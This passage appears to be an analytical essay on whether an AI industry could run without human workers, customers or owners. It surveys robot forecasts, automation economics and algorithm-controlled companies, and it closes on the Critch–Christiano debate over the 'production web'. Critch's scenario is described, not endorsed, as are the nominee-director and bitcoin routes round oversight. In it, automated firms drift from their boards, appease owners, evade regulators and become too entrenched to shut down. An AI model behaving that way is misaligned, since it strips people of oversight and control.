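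The extrapolation is still useful because it separates the time needed for manufacturing from the wait for a good enough robot. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. The table shows when companies would have made 10 million and 100 million humanoids if annual production kept doubling from that level.

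| Production doubles every | 10 million made by | 100 million made by |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2030 | 2032 |
| Year | 2033 | 2036 |
| Two years | 2038 | 2045 |

These dates don't account for robots wearing out, and today's humanoids could not do the work. But Lee's 10 to 20 years for manufacturing is roughly consistent with a doubling every one to two years, so it isn't especially pessimistic. Most of his 50-year median must be the wait for a robot worth making in such numbers. The timing also depends on how many robots are needed. Cotra talks about millions of robots, which factories could make several years sooner than 100 million.

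Market analysts expect slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030. The research firm Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). At that rate, it would take almost 40 years to make 100 million. But a robot that could replace almost any manual worker would probably sell far better than these forecasts assume.

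Lee's best evidence for delay is that Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's cars both spread slowly after the technology worked. Waymo still has to build the cars and get regulators' approval. Both examples are imperfect guides to a chip factory, which can keep its robots away from the public, but they are better guides to the rest of the supply chain, since a power line or a small mine is more like a city street than a factory floor.

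If AI far more intelligent than people invented the tiny self-copying machines Cotra has in mind, the date when the industry could run without people would depend mostly on how soon such AI existed. We could learn very little about that date from the number of robots.

### Automated research and automated labour

Very capable AI could arrive sooner if AI takes over AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no people involved, by the end of 2028. He argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it. He expects the first demonstration to involve a model smaller than the best ones.

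Others are less confident. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation by the same date at a little under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. AI solved famous problems through persistence, without being able to ask deep new questions, and Patel thinks persistence will also work in AI research because companies care more about whether a method works than why.

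Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of labour in general was 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips could improve themselves enormously before progress slowed. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Erdil's timelines also seem to have shortened. The first part of Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI and full automation may be different milestones, so it is unclear how much his forecasts have changed.

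The dates also differ because they refer to different events. AI research needs only software and chips, and a program can check many of the results. Automating all labour requires robots as well. Self-sufficient AI requires robots in mines and power stations but not in nurseries or restaurants, so it could arrive before full automation. It could also arrive later, because companies would have to install the machines throughout the supply chain.

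People who expect all three events soon generally think the first would bring about the others. Kokotajlo expects automated research to produce AI that learns from far less data. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, makes the same prediction and adds that such systems could pick up mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. After that, automating the industry would mostly require building and deploying enough robots. Erdil's date of 2040 is much closer to Cotra's than to Lee's, even though Erdil doubts that research will accelerate that much.

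### The unclear period

Planned Obsolescence also describes three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner only makes the computer play worse. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people.

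Cotra thinks AI research would probably stop within weeks if AI agents replaced every researcher today, though she wouldn't be totally shocked if its automation had already reached adequacy. She expects it to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. That would leave about half of her ten years for machines to take over the physical work.

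Adequacy in producing AI, including the chips and power, is close to what Cotra means by self-sufficiency. It would be hard to notice when AI reached this point. As Cotra points out, nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could barely manage alone. A chip factory would have even less reason to operate without staff to test whether the machines could manage.

The industry could become self-sufficient years before it laid many people off. Workers would still make a factory much more productive after it had stopped strictly needing them, so companies would keep paying them. Employment figures would therefore not show when the industry became able to run without people. A company could find out sooner whether a factory or power station still needed its staff by running it for a month with them on call and recording every time they had to step in.

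Some weaker milestones should be easier to see. The first would probably be Lee's society of earpieces. After that, the required human workforce might fall to a million, then 100,000, then a few thousand. Cotra thinks the last of these matters most for an AI takeover.

### Signs to watch

Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine". If robots improve quickly but companies make few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role beside specialised machines. Cotra would count any machine that takes over supply-chain work. Toyota estimates that it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial equipment, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). If Toyota goes ahead, that would support Cotra's forecast more than it would weaken Lee's.

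Production of humanoid robots is growing fast, but most of them are not doing industrial work. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 and logistics for 5 per cent, while more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, data collection and research. Theme parks, shops and other public places drove growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still running trials, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects industrial use to grow more noticeably in the first half of 2027, which will be an early test of whether humanoids are moving into industrial work.

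Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary by source, so changes over time are best tracked using just one. IDC's figures, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply that companies shipped about 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100 for the same period.

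Humanoid robots are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more durable. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. But some leading robotic hands still wear out after about a month of warehouse work. A hand that lasted for years, or that another robot could cheaply repair, would remove one of Lee's main objections.

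Cotra would like a graph of how well robot hands perform, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. Demonstration videos are a poor substitute for such a graph because, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which would be easier to check.

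A robotics founder quoted by Hindustan Times expects that within two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. This would show little about self-sufficiency if the motors and chips came from ordinary factories.

The number to watch for chip plants is wafers made per employee. In 2022, TSMC said its first two plants in Arizona would make more than 600,000 wafers a year and employ about 4,500 people, or roughly 130 wafers per employee a year. Cotra's forecast would look much more likely if new plants making similar chips planned for 1,000 per employee, and much less likely if they still planned for about 130 in the early 2030s.

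The number of people the industry still needs would be the most direct sign of how close it is to running without them, but there is no count yet to compare with Cotra's guess. Even a rough count would be useful, because repeating it with the same method would show whether the number was falling.

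## Would it need human customers, savers or owners?

Even if machines did all the AI industry's work, the industry might still depend on people's money. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell what the centres produce, and much of the money to buy it ultimately comes from people who earn wages. A common objection to the idea of an independent AI industry is that it would ruin itself, because if machines took everyone's jobs, nobody could afford to buy what the machines made.

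### The missing buyers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this worry in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, several identical firms sell the same product and decide how many of their workers to replace with AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then has less to spend, and all the firms share the lost sales.

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI does the same work for $60. If dismissed workers recover a quarter of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the firms' product, the firms together lose $60 of sales. In a market of ten firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $6 of this and saves $40. It gains $34, while the firms as a group lose $20. If every task is equally easy to automate, they all replace everyone, although they would all earn more if none of them did.

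The result depends on what the owners do with their extra income, and the basic model assumes they spend none of it on the firms' product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this money stays in the economy. Owners save more of their income than workers do, but interest rates would normally fall until somebody borrowed and invested the savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this adjustment could fail if rates were already near zero, or if workers had lost their income permanently and so could not borrow to cover a temporary shortfall. The model is a good reason to think that firms selling to ordinary workers could hurt themselves by automating. It matters less for a chip factory, whose customers are other companies.

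In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Alex Imas of Google DeepMind discussed what it would take for AI to shrink the economy. He said that rich owners would have to stop wanting to buy anything more and also stop investing. He finds this very unlikely, because it would mean that people had invented AGI and didn't want to build more data centres to run it.

Imas also said that demand could collapse in the Great Depression because technology was not advancing. That comparison is shaky. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that American productivity grew quickly in the 1930s, so a slump and rapid technical progress can evidently happen together. But the slump ended, and investment can replace a lot of consumer spending. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment contributed more to US growth than consumer spending did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see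 this as an early sign of strain on consumers, but it also shows companies keeping an economy growing by buying from one another.

### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve the human race. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

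Then the company replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each change raises profits. Later an algorithm-run investment fund buys the company, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would make goods for other automated companies. They could open mines, build roads and factories, and perhaps travel into space. Alexander calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", though its growth figures would look as healthy as today's.

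He also describes the smallest version he can think of. One company makes steel and sells it for money or mining robots. Another makes mining robots and sells them for money or steel. The two could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then argues against his own idea. People existed before companies did, so the first companies had to sell to people. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company serves human demand directly or indirectly. The money in any investment fund also came from people originally, so he thinks people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop, but Alexander can't see why anyone would want to.

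The remaining possibility is an accident. Two pricing algorithms once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million without anyone intending it. Companies' purposes could also drift as the chain between them and people grew longer. Alexander imagines a hundred layers between a raw-material company and the nearest human customer, each slightly out of line with the next. If, for illustration, each layer kept 99 per cent of the purpose passed to it, 37 per cent would survive a hundred layers. If each kept 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would. His real-world example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in price signals, and he isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

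The weakest step in his counterargument is the claim that nobody would want a closed loop. Mark Zuckerberg could make Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but he leaves most of it in the company to build more data centres, according to Patel's interview. An owner like this only has to prefer growth to spending, not to want a pointless economy. People who never tire of accumulating capital save more than people who do, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth. Imas objected that returns on investment should fall as capital accumulates, which would encourage the rich to spend more. This objection is weakest in an industrial explosion, because returns would stay low only if growth was slow.

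Alexander's history of companies also explains only where they came from, and a company that started out serving people can later find better customers. Nvidia began by selling graphics chips to people who played video games, and now sells mostly to data centres.

### Machines as customers

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more directly that machines could be those customers. It says demand has no value in itself, because companies trade to get something in return. Somebody with a lot of food could feed it to lions, but the lions would give almost nothing back. An AI company that uses electricity and does useful work in exchange is as good a customer as a person who eats and works, and a better one if it needs fewer resources for the same work.

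cousin_it suggests growth as a purpose for the economy, for readers who still feel it must have one. An AI company with some land could make goods and sell them to other companies to acquire more land. Some companies might keep a few people in charge, but competition would make them behave like the others. People would be like the native creatures in the video game Factorio, which scurry around beside huge automated factories and have nothing the factory owners want.

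The logic is hard to fault, and it fits Binder's growth model, in which human consumption only slows the expansion. The argument is a version of Say's law, which holds that supply creates its own demand. Economist Laurence Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* explains the law with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each can pay for the other's product with their own, but if neither is sure that the other will trade, both might stop producing and pick berries instead. An economy of machines could have slumps for the same reason, if factories stood idle while each waited for orders from the rest. Any company willing to invest could end such a slump, so it wouldn't necessarily take people to do it.

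Today's AI industry is far from a closed loop. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, told Patel that in one sense nobody has yet fully automated the production of anything, because people made the machines and the machines' parts. When economists count wages all the way down the supply chain, about half the value of US computer and electronic products goes to workers, who spend it on things such as food and housing. Trammell expects companies to eventually automate the whole supply chain of some goods, which he thinks will be a new kind of change.

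### The machine economy and the human economy

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch separates the industries an independent AI industry would need from those it could abandon. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, which he lists as mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental care. Critch expects the machine economy to flourish and the human economy to languish.

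Critch believes that a fairly small set of industries could exclude people from the economy as both producers and consumers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes a production web that grows out of trade between robot-run factories that can build almost anything and companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities.

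A self-sustaining set of industries can be small because machine industries buy little directly from farms, hospitals or schools. They rely on these mostly because their workers eat, fall ill and need training. If robots replaced the workers, most of this reliance would end, so an industry that became materially independent would also be close to not needing the human economy. Some direct purchases would remain. Aircraft tyres, for instance, contain a lot of natural rubber, which people collect by cutting the bark of rubber trees. Machines would have to tap the trees or make a good enough substitute.

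In practice the human and machine economies overlap. The same power company supplies homes and data centres, and the same trucks carry food and ore. A company can serve people and still belong to the machine economy, as long as it could survive losing them as customers. US households buy more than a third of the country's electricity, so a utility that lost them would have to spread the cost of its power stations and lines over its remaining customers. If demand from data centres were growing fast enough, it might make up for most of the loss. Nobody publishes figures on how many human customers each industry could lose and still cover its costs, though they would be a better measure of economic independence than the share of jobs that machines have taken.

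### Expansion without savings from wages

Growing industries also need money before they have anything to sell. Some of it comes from wages, through pension contributions and bank deposits. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself without these savings. They use "artificial labour" to mean AI and robots that do people's jobs, but that a company can own and buy more of, like other machines.

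In their model, the economy produces

Y = K^α · M^(1−α), where M = [(1−β)·a^θ·L^ρ + β·Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, K is physical capital such as buildings and equipment, L is human labour and Λ is artificial labour. The most important variable is β, the share of tasks that artificial labour does, which runs from 0 to 1. The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do, and ρ sets how easily artificial labour can replace people. Owners of capital receive the share α of all income, and workers and owners of artificial labour divide the rest.

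Each group saves a fixed fraction of its income. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the two groups of owners save enough to pay for all the necessary investment:

σ_K·Y_K + σ_Λ·Y_Λ ≥ T

The left side contains the incomes from capital and artificial labour, each multiplied by the fraction that its owners save. T is the cost of maintaining the buildings, machines and AI systems and of automating some further tasks. Workers' savings don't appear.

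For example, suppose output is 100, capital earns 40 per cent of it, both groups of owners save half their income, and the investment costs 30.

| | Now | More automation | More automation, lower output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Income from artificial labour | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Wages | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Owners' savings | 27.5 | 35 | 31.5 |

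At first the owners are 2.5 short and need workers' savings. When artificial labour's income doubles, the owners can cover the cost themselves. They can still cover it in the last column, although the economy produces a tenth less than at the start. The paper's most surprising result is that automation can pay for itself by moving income from workers to owners, even if it makes the economy less productive.

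The example leaves out that, in the model, automating further tasks usually becomes more expensive as fewer remain, so T rises too. Breakaway lasts only if each step adds at least as much to the owners' savings as to the cost.

Breakaway can happen while people still do many of the tasks, and an economy that has automated nearly everything may still need workers' savings. Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer either. Adding artificial labour raises total wages if it is a poor substitute for people and lowers them if it is a good one. With the numbers above, total wages fall if a 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of human labour makes companies cut their use of it, relative to AI, by more than 2.5 per cent. Edhan and Hellman also find that if raising money from workers costs investors extra, investors may start to rely less on that money while it is still worth having, because they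 expect wages to shrink.

All of this is theory, and Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. They assume that people save the same fraction of their income whatever the return, though real savers respond to returns. They also assume that companies sell everything they make at competitive prices, so the model can't be used to answer the objection about missing customers. Alphabet, for example, could pay for many data centres without using anyone's pension savings, but it earns most of its revenue from advertising, which is only worth buying if people have money to spend.

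More importantly, the savers on the left side of the condition are still people. An industry that reached breakaway would no longer need wage earners' savings, but it would still use its shareholders' money.

### Robots Are Us

In another model, automation destroys the savings it needs. The working paper *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015, revised 2018) divides life into two periods of 30 to 40 years. People work in the first and spend everything they have left in the second. Some write code, which combines with equipment to make goods. Others provide services that only people can, which the paper represents as prayer.

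Benzell and colleagues then suppose that an invention lets 70 per cent of code survive from one period to the next, where none did before. At first companies want more programmers, and wages rise by 7.6 per cent. But old code piles up, and new programmers have to compete with code that earlier programmers wrote. In the long run wages are 24.8 per cent lower than at the start. Only the young save, and they save out of their wages, so lower wages leave less money for equipment. After six periods the economy has over 50 per cent more code and 65 per cent less equipment.

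The outcome depends heavily on how much of their income young people save.

| Change from the starting level | Young save 20 per cent | Young save 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

No country's workers save anywhere near 85 per cent of their pay, so the second column shows only that the decline is avoidable in principle. Benzell and colleagues also find that the decline disappears if code can fully replace equipment.

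*Robots Are Us* differs from Edhan and Hellman's model mainly in who owns the machines. Its owners are retired people who spend their wealth before they die, while Edhan and Hellman's are a separate group that goes on saving. In models where families pass their wealth down, a shortage of equipment would raise interest rates, which would lead people to save more and prevent the decline. Kotlikoff thinks such models are unrealistic, because there is hardly any evidence that people in rich countries generally care about later generations in this way. He points out that older generations leave behind large public debts and environmental damage.

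That may be a fair description of the typical household, but a few people own much of the AI industry, and Kotlikoff himself says ownership of code is highly concentrated. Companies also save for their owners by keeping profits. In the model, retired people need young workers to buy their shares, but a real company can buy back its own shares, though that leaves it less to invest. A few owners who kept reinvesting could be enough, since an industry that doubles every year can start very small.

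The paper also assumes that only people write new code, which was reasonable in 2015. AI that writes its own code would cut programmers' wages faster, and Kotlikoff expects a worse outcome for future generations. But even he generally expects the economy to settle at a permanently lower level rather than collapse. His model therefore gives more reason to worry that automation could lower people's living standards than that the machines would stop running.

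### What a share would be worth

People who owned every share of an industry that no longer needed their work, purchases or wages could be extremely rich. Alexander hoped governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares, and thought the results would be very good, at least for a while. He also thought the results could become ridiculous, because an economy that grew much faster than the population might end up bringing its owners glacier water from Pluto.

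Imas would rather people received shares than government payments. Imas told Patel it would be really dangerous for people to depend on whoever is in power for their basic needs, whereas shareholders have property rights. It is hard to decide which shares to hand out. Patel asked what would happen if people received shares in Anthropic and a robotics company then took over Anthropic's business. Trammell suggested that the government could raise a broad tax and buy the shares at market price, rather than seize whichever company was famous.

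Shareholders also depend on the state, because courts enforce their rights. A typical share lets its holder vote, receive part of any profits the directors pay out, sue if the directors break the law, and sell the share. These rights are useful only if somebody can find out what the company is doing. Meta's ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, but they still do well out of the company, partly because auditors and analysts can check its accounts. If automated companies made millions of contracts a day with one another, auditors would need AI to tell them whether the companies had made a profit. In the "production web", a scenario in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has replied that owners could get their own AI advisers.

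A share can still be valuable to someone who doesn't understand the business. A baby can benefit from a trust fund for years because the trustees have a legal duty to the baby and other adults can take them to court. Human shareholders would be in a similar position, except that there might be no people who understood the companies well enough to challenge the AI systems running them. Shareholders would do well if the AI systems that ran and checked the companies acted in their interest. Otherwise, they might not discover the problem until the dividends stopped or the companies ignored their votes.

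### Companies with no people in them

The law may not require human owners. Delaware corporations need human directors, but US states also offer the limited liability company (LLC), which is much more flexible. An LLC's owners, called members, can use a contract, called an operating agreement, to set almost any rules for running it.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could create a company with no people in it. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement saying that the company will do whatever a particular computer program decides, and then leaves the company. Under the model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule. The program would not be a legal person, but it would control a company that was one and could own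 property, sign contracts and go to court.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found the idea alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that they would at first do best in crime, where it is a great advantage to have no human controller who can be arrested. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Companies can also move their registration to places with looser rules, and states compete for the fees, so LoPucki thought a ban in any one state would achieve little.

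The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and Scherer doubted that courts would accept a reading that accidentally gave software most of the powers of a legal person. Bayern answered in 2019 that judges usually apply business law as it is written. The question remains unsettled because no court has ruled on a company like this.

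Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws may not close Bayern's loophole, since the legal person would be the company rather than the AI. Organisations without owners already exist. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for well over a century and spends much of its income on scientific research. Alexander imagined something similar, an automated charity programmed to prefer funding mathematics. He expected such entities to matter only in proportion to their wealth, which would start out small. But that wealth could keep growing if they never spent on themselves and reinvested forever.

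The Carlsberg Foundation still has a board of people, and a company would find it hard in practice to operate without people in charge. US banks, for example, have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. To get around this, Alexander suggested an automated version of Uber that would take payment in bitcoin and reward anybody who supplied it with computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest all the drivers and passengers to destroy the company.

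An automated company would probably find it easier to have a human director or shareholder in name only. Agencies already supply "nominee" directors and shareholders, who sign documents for clients that don't want to be named on them. One nominee could meet the requirements of the company register and the bank without making any decisions.

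## Why would people let it happen?

Hardly anyone wants people to lose control of an AI industry. Before that happened, people would have to accept many arrangements like the use of a nominee director, who signs the papers and leaves the decisions to somebody else or to a program. The usual explanation for why they might is competition. When a company gets a job done faster or more cheaply by giving it to AI, its rivals have to do the same or lose business. Each decision makes sense to the manager who makes it, and nobody has to plan the overall result.

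### The production web

Critch's production web is the best-known version of this argument. He tells the story four times in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Software companies turn it into assistants for managers, which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and office relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and some companies use it to replace their chief executives. Companies that hold back start to fall behind.

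The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another and gradually form a network of materials firms, builders, utilities and robot-run factories. One company develops an engineering version of the assistant that can improve the original. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the network no longer needs anything from outside.

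People tolerate this because they benefit from it. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace the companies' payments. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down.

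In the second version, coding assistants replace the engineers first, and one of them then writes the software that replaces the managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed company reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Some people eventually ask for a shutdown, but governments could achieve it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

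Critch argues that the order hardly matters, and calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues if somebody interferes with one step, and agent-agnostic because any firm or program could take each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, and whoever is in front leads the way. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person not to go. Similarly, if a government stopped one company from automating, another would take its place.

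In the fourth version, the same process happens quickly. A company releases free software for building automated organisations, which are programs that arrange deals and keep a cut. Within five months, these programs have made deals with almost every major company. By the end of the year, they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving existing homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. Factories that build more factories then spread across the Earth.

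Critch takes no position on whether events could move this fast, and the engineering evidence suggests that they couldn't. His self-copying factories take about six hours to build, while Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months. But the presents would discourage resistance at any speed, because people rarely organise against something that is making them richer.

The pressure to automate is easy to believe. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms lose some of their own customers by automating. In Critch's story, the owners also lose control of their companies, which is harder to explain.

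### Would a loyal company stop serving its owners?

Paul Christiano pressed Critch on this in the comments. He accepted that competition would make companies automate, and that even a company that faithfully served its shareholders would replace its staff, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. But he could not see at what point such a company would start to act against its shareholders. He asked why it would stop paying them if every machine in it was trying to benefit them, and why the automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong. He also asked why, if food or oxygen were running short, loyal machines wouldn't work as hard to secure them as they worked to secure electricity.

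Critch answered that the boards would give up their oversight gradually. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The AI may warn that with fewer meetings it will follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

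As a made-up example of this trap, suppose two rivals each earn $10 million a year, and each board thinks its oversight is worth another $1 million. A company that drops its board meetings while its rival keeps them takes $2 million of the rival's profit.

| | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meetings | $11 million | $9 million |
| Drop the meetings | $12 million | $10 million |

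A board is $1 million better off if it drops the meetings, whatever its rival does. But if both boards drop them, each ends up with $10 million instead of $11 million.

Christiano replied that Critch was describing a badly aligned AI. Alignment research is meant to prevent exactly this failure, in which a chief executive keeps the board happy from one meeting to the next while drifting away from what the board wants. A loyal system would stay loyal between meetings, so the board could skip most of them and lose little. In the table, oversight would then be worth almost nothing and the trap would do little harm.

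Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. He noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is close to 0, so a system that is very slightly off at each step could end up far from where it started. That is true if the errors build up and nobody corrects them. Another participant suggested that the disagreement comes down to how hard it is to check an AI system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and better rules could make sure companies keep checking. If each check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system, the problem is mainly technical, as Christiano says.

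They also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Critch worried that owners who want only more resources would outgrow owners who also want other things. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. The table shows what happens to an owner who spends more on people while everybody else reinvests 99 per cent of their income. It assumes that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, and it covers a 10,000-fold expansion of the economy, or about 13 doublings.

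| Share of income the owner reinvests | What remains of the owner's original share of world wealth | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 69 per cent | 6,900-fold |
| 90 per cent | 43 per cent | 4,300-fold |
| 75 per cent | 11 per cent | 1,100-fold |
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 100-fold |

Christiano used the first row as his example and guessed that the owner's share would fall by about half, so the calculation is more favourable to his argument than his own guess. He thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy. Even the owner in the last row becomes 100 times richer, but with 1 per cent of their former share, they might have trouble defending what they own.

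Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a business culture that prizes growth above everything could gain a small lead, and rivals would copy it because that was the easiest way to keep up. Each step would be too small to alarm the people in charge. Christiano asked why that culture would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest now to have more influence later.

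Critch suggested that groups with one simple aim cooperate more easily than groups with many, so the parts of rival companies whose only aim is production might work together better than the companies themselves do. Christiano thought this contradicted the story, in which the companies compete. An American firm that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose out. Critch's only example was two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less, which ordinary companies also do when it suits both of them. Christiano's argument was stronger on this point.

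Two other researchers doubted that the boards would be as helpless as Critch supposed. Vanessa Kosoy argued that people with loyal AI systems could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. Carl Shulman argued that a few governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, have enough power to force a slowdown. Their leaders would have every reason to use that power if AI advisers they trusted told them that everyone, including them, was about to die. Shulman conceded that the two countries might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

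By the end, Christiano had granted that a well-aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and that companies would be more likely to use aligned systems if they coordinated better. Critch had granted that his web as a whole was misaligned and that progress on alignment would help. They still disagreed about what standard owners would require of an AI system. Critch expects companies to use a system as soon as it is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which is a much lower standard than being safe for everyone. Christiano found it odd that owners would be so careless, because they too lose their profits in the story.

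If AI systems are loyal, competition alone doesn't explain why their owners would lose control. But most people own very little of the AI industry, and their influence over it comes from things other than ownership.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI did the work instead, the dependence would disappear, and people's deliberate control would weaken too, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

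People can buy what they want mainly because somebody pays them to work. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to reduce the workers' share. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire a person, but face few such requirements when they use AI. A company can copy an AI system in moments, while a person takes years to train. If people expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, so companies will have to rely on AI even sooner.

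Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schools and wider political rights, because governments wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If a government taxed AI companies and used AI to keep order, neither the need for citizens' taxes nor the need for willing police would limit its behaviour.

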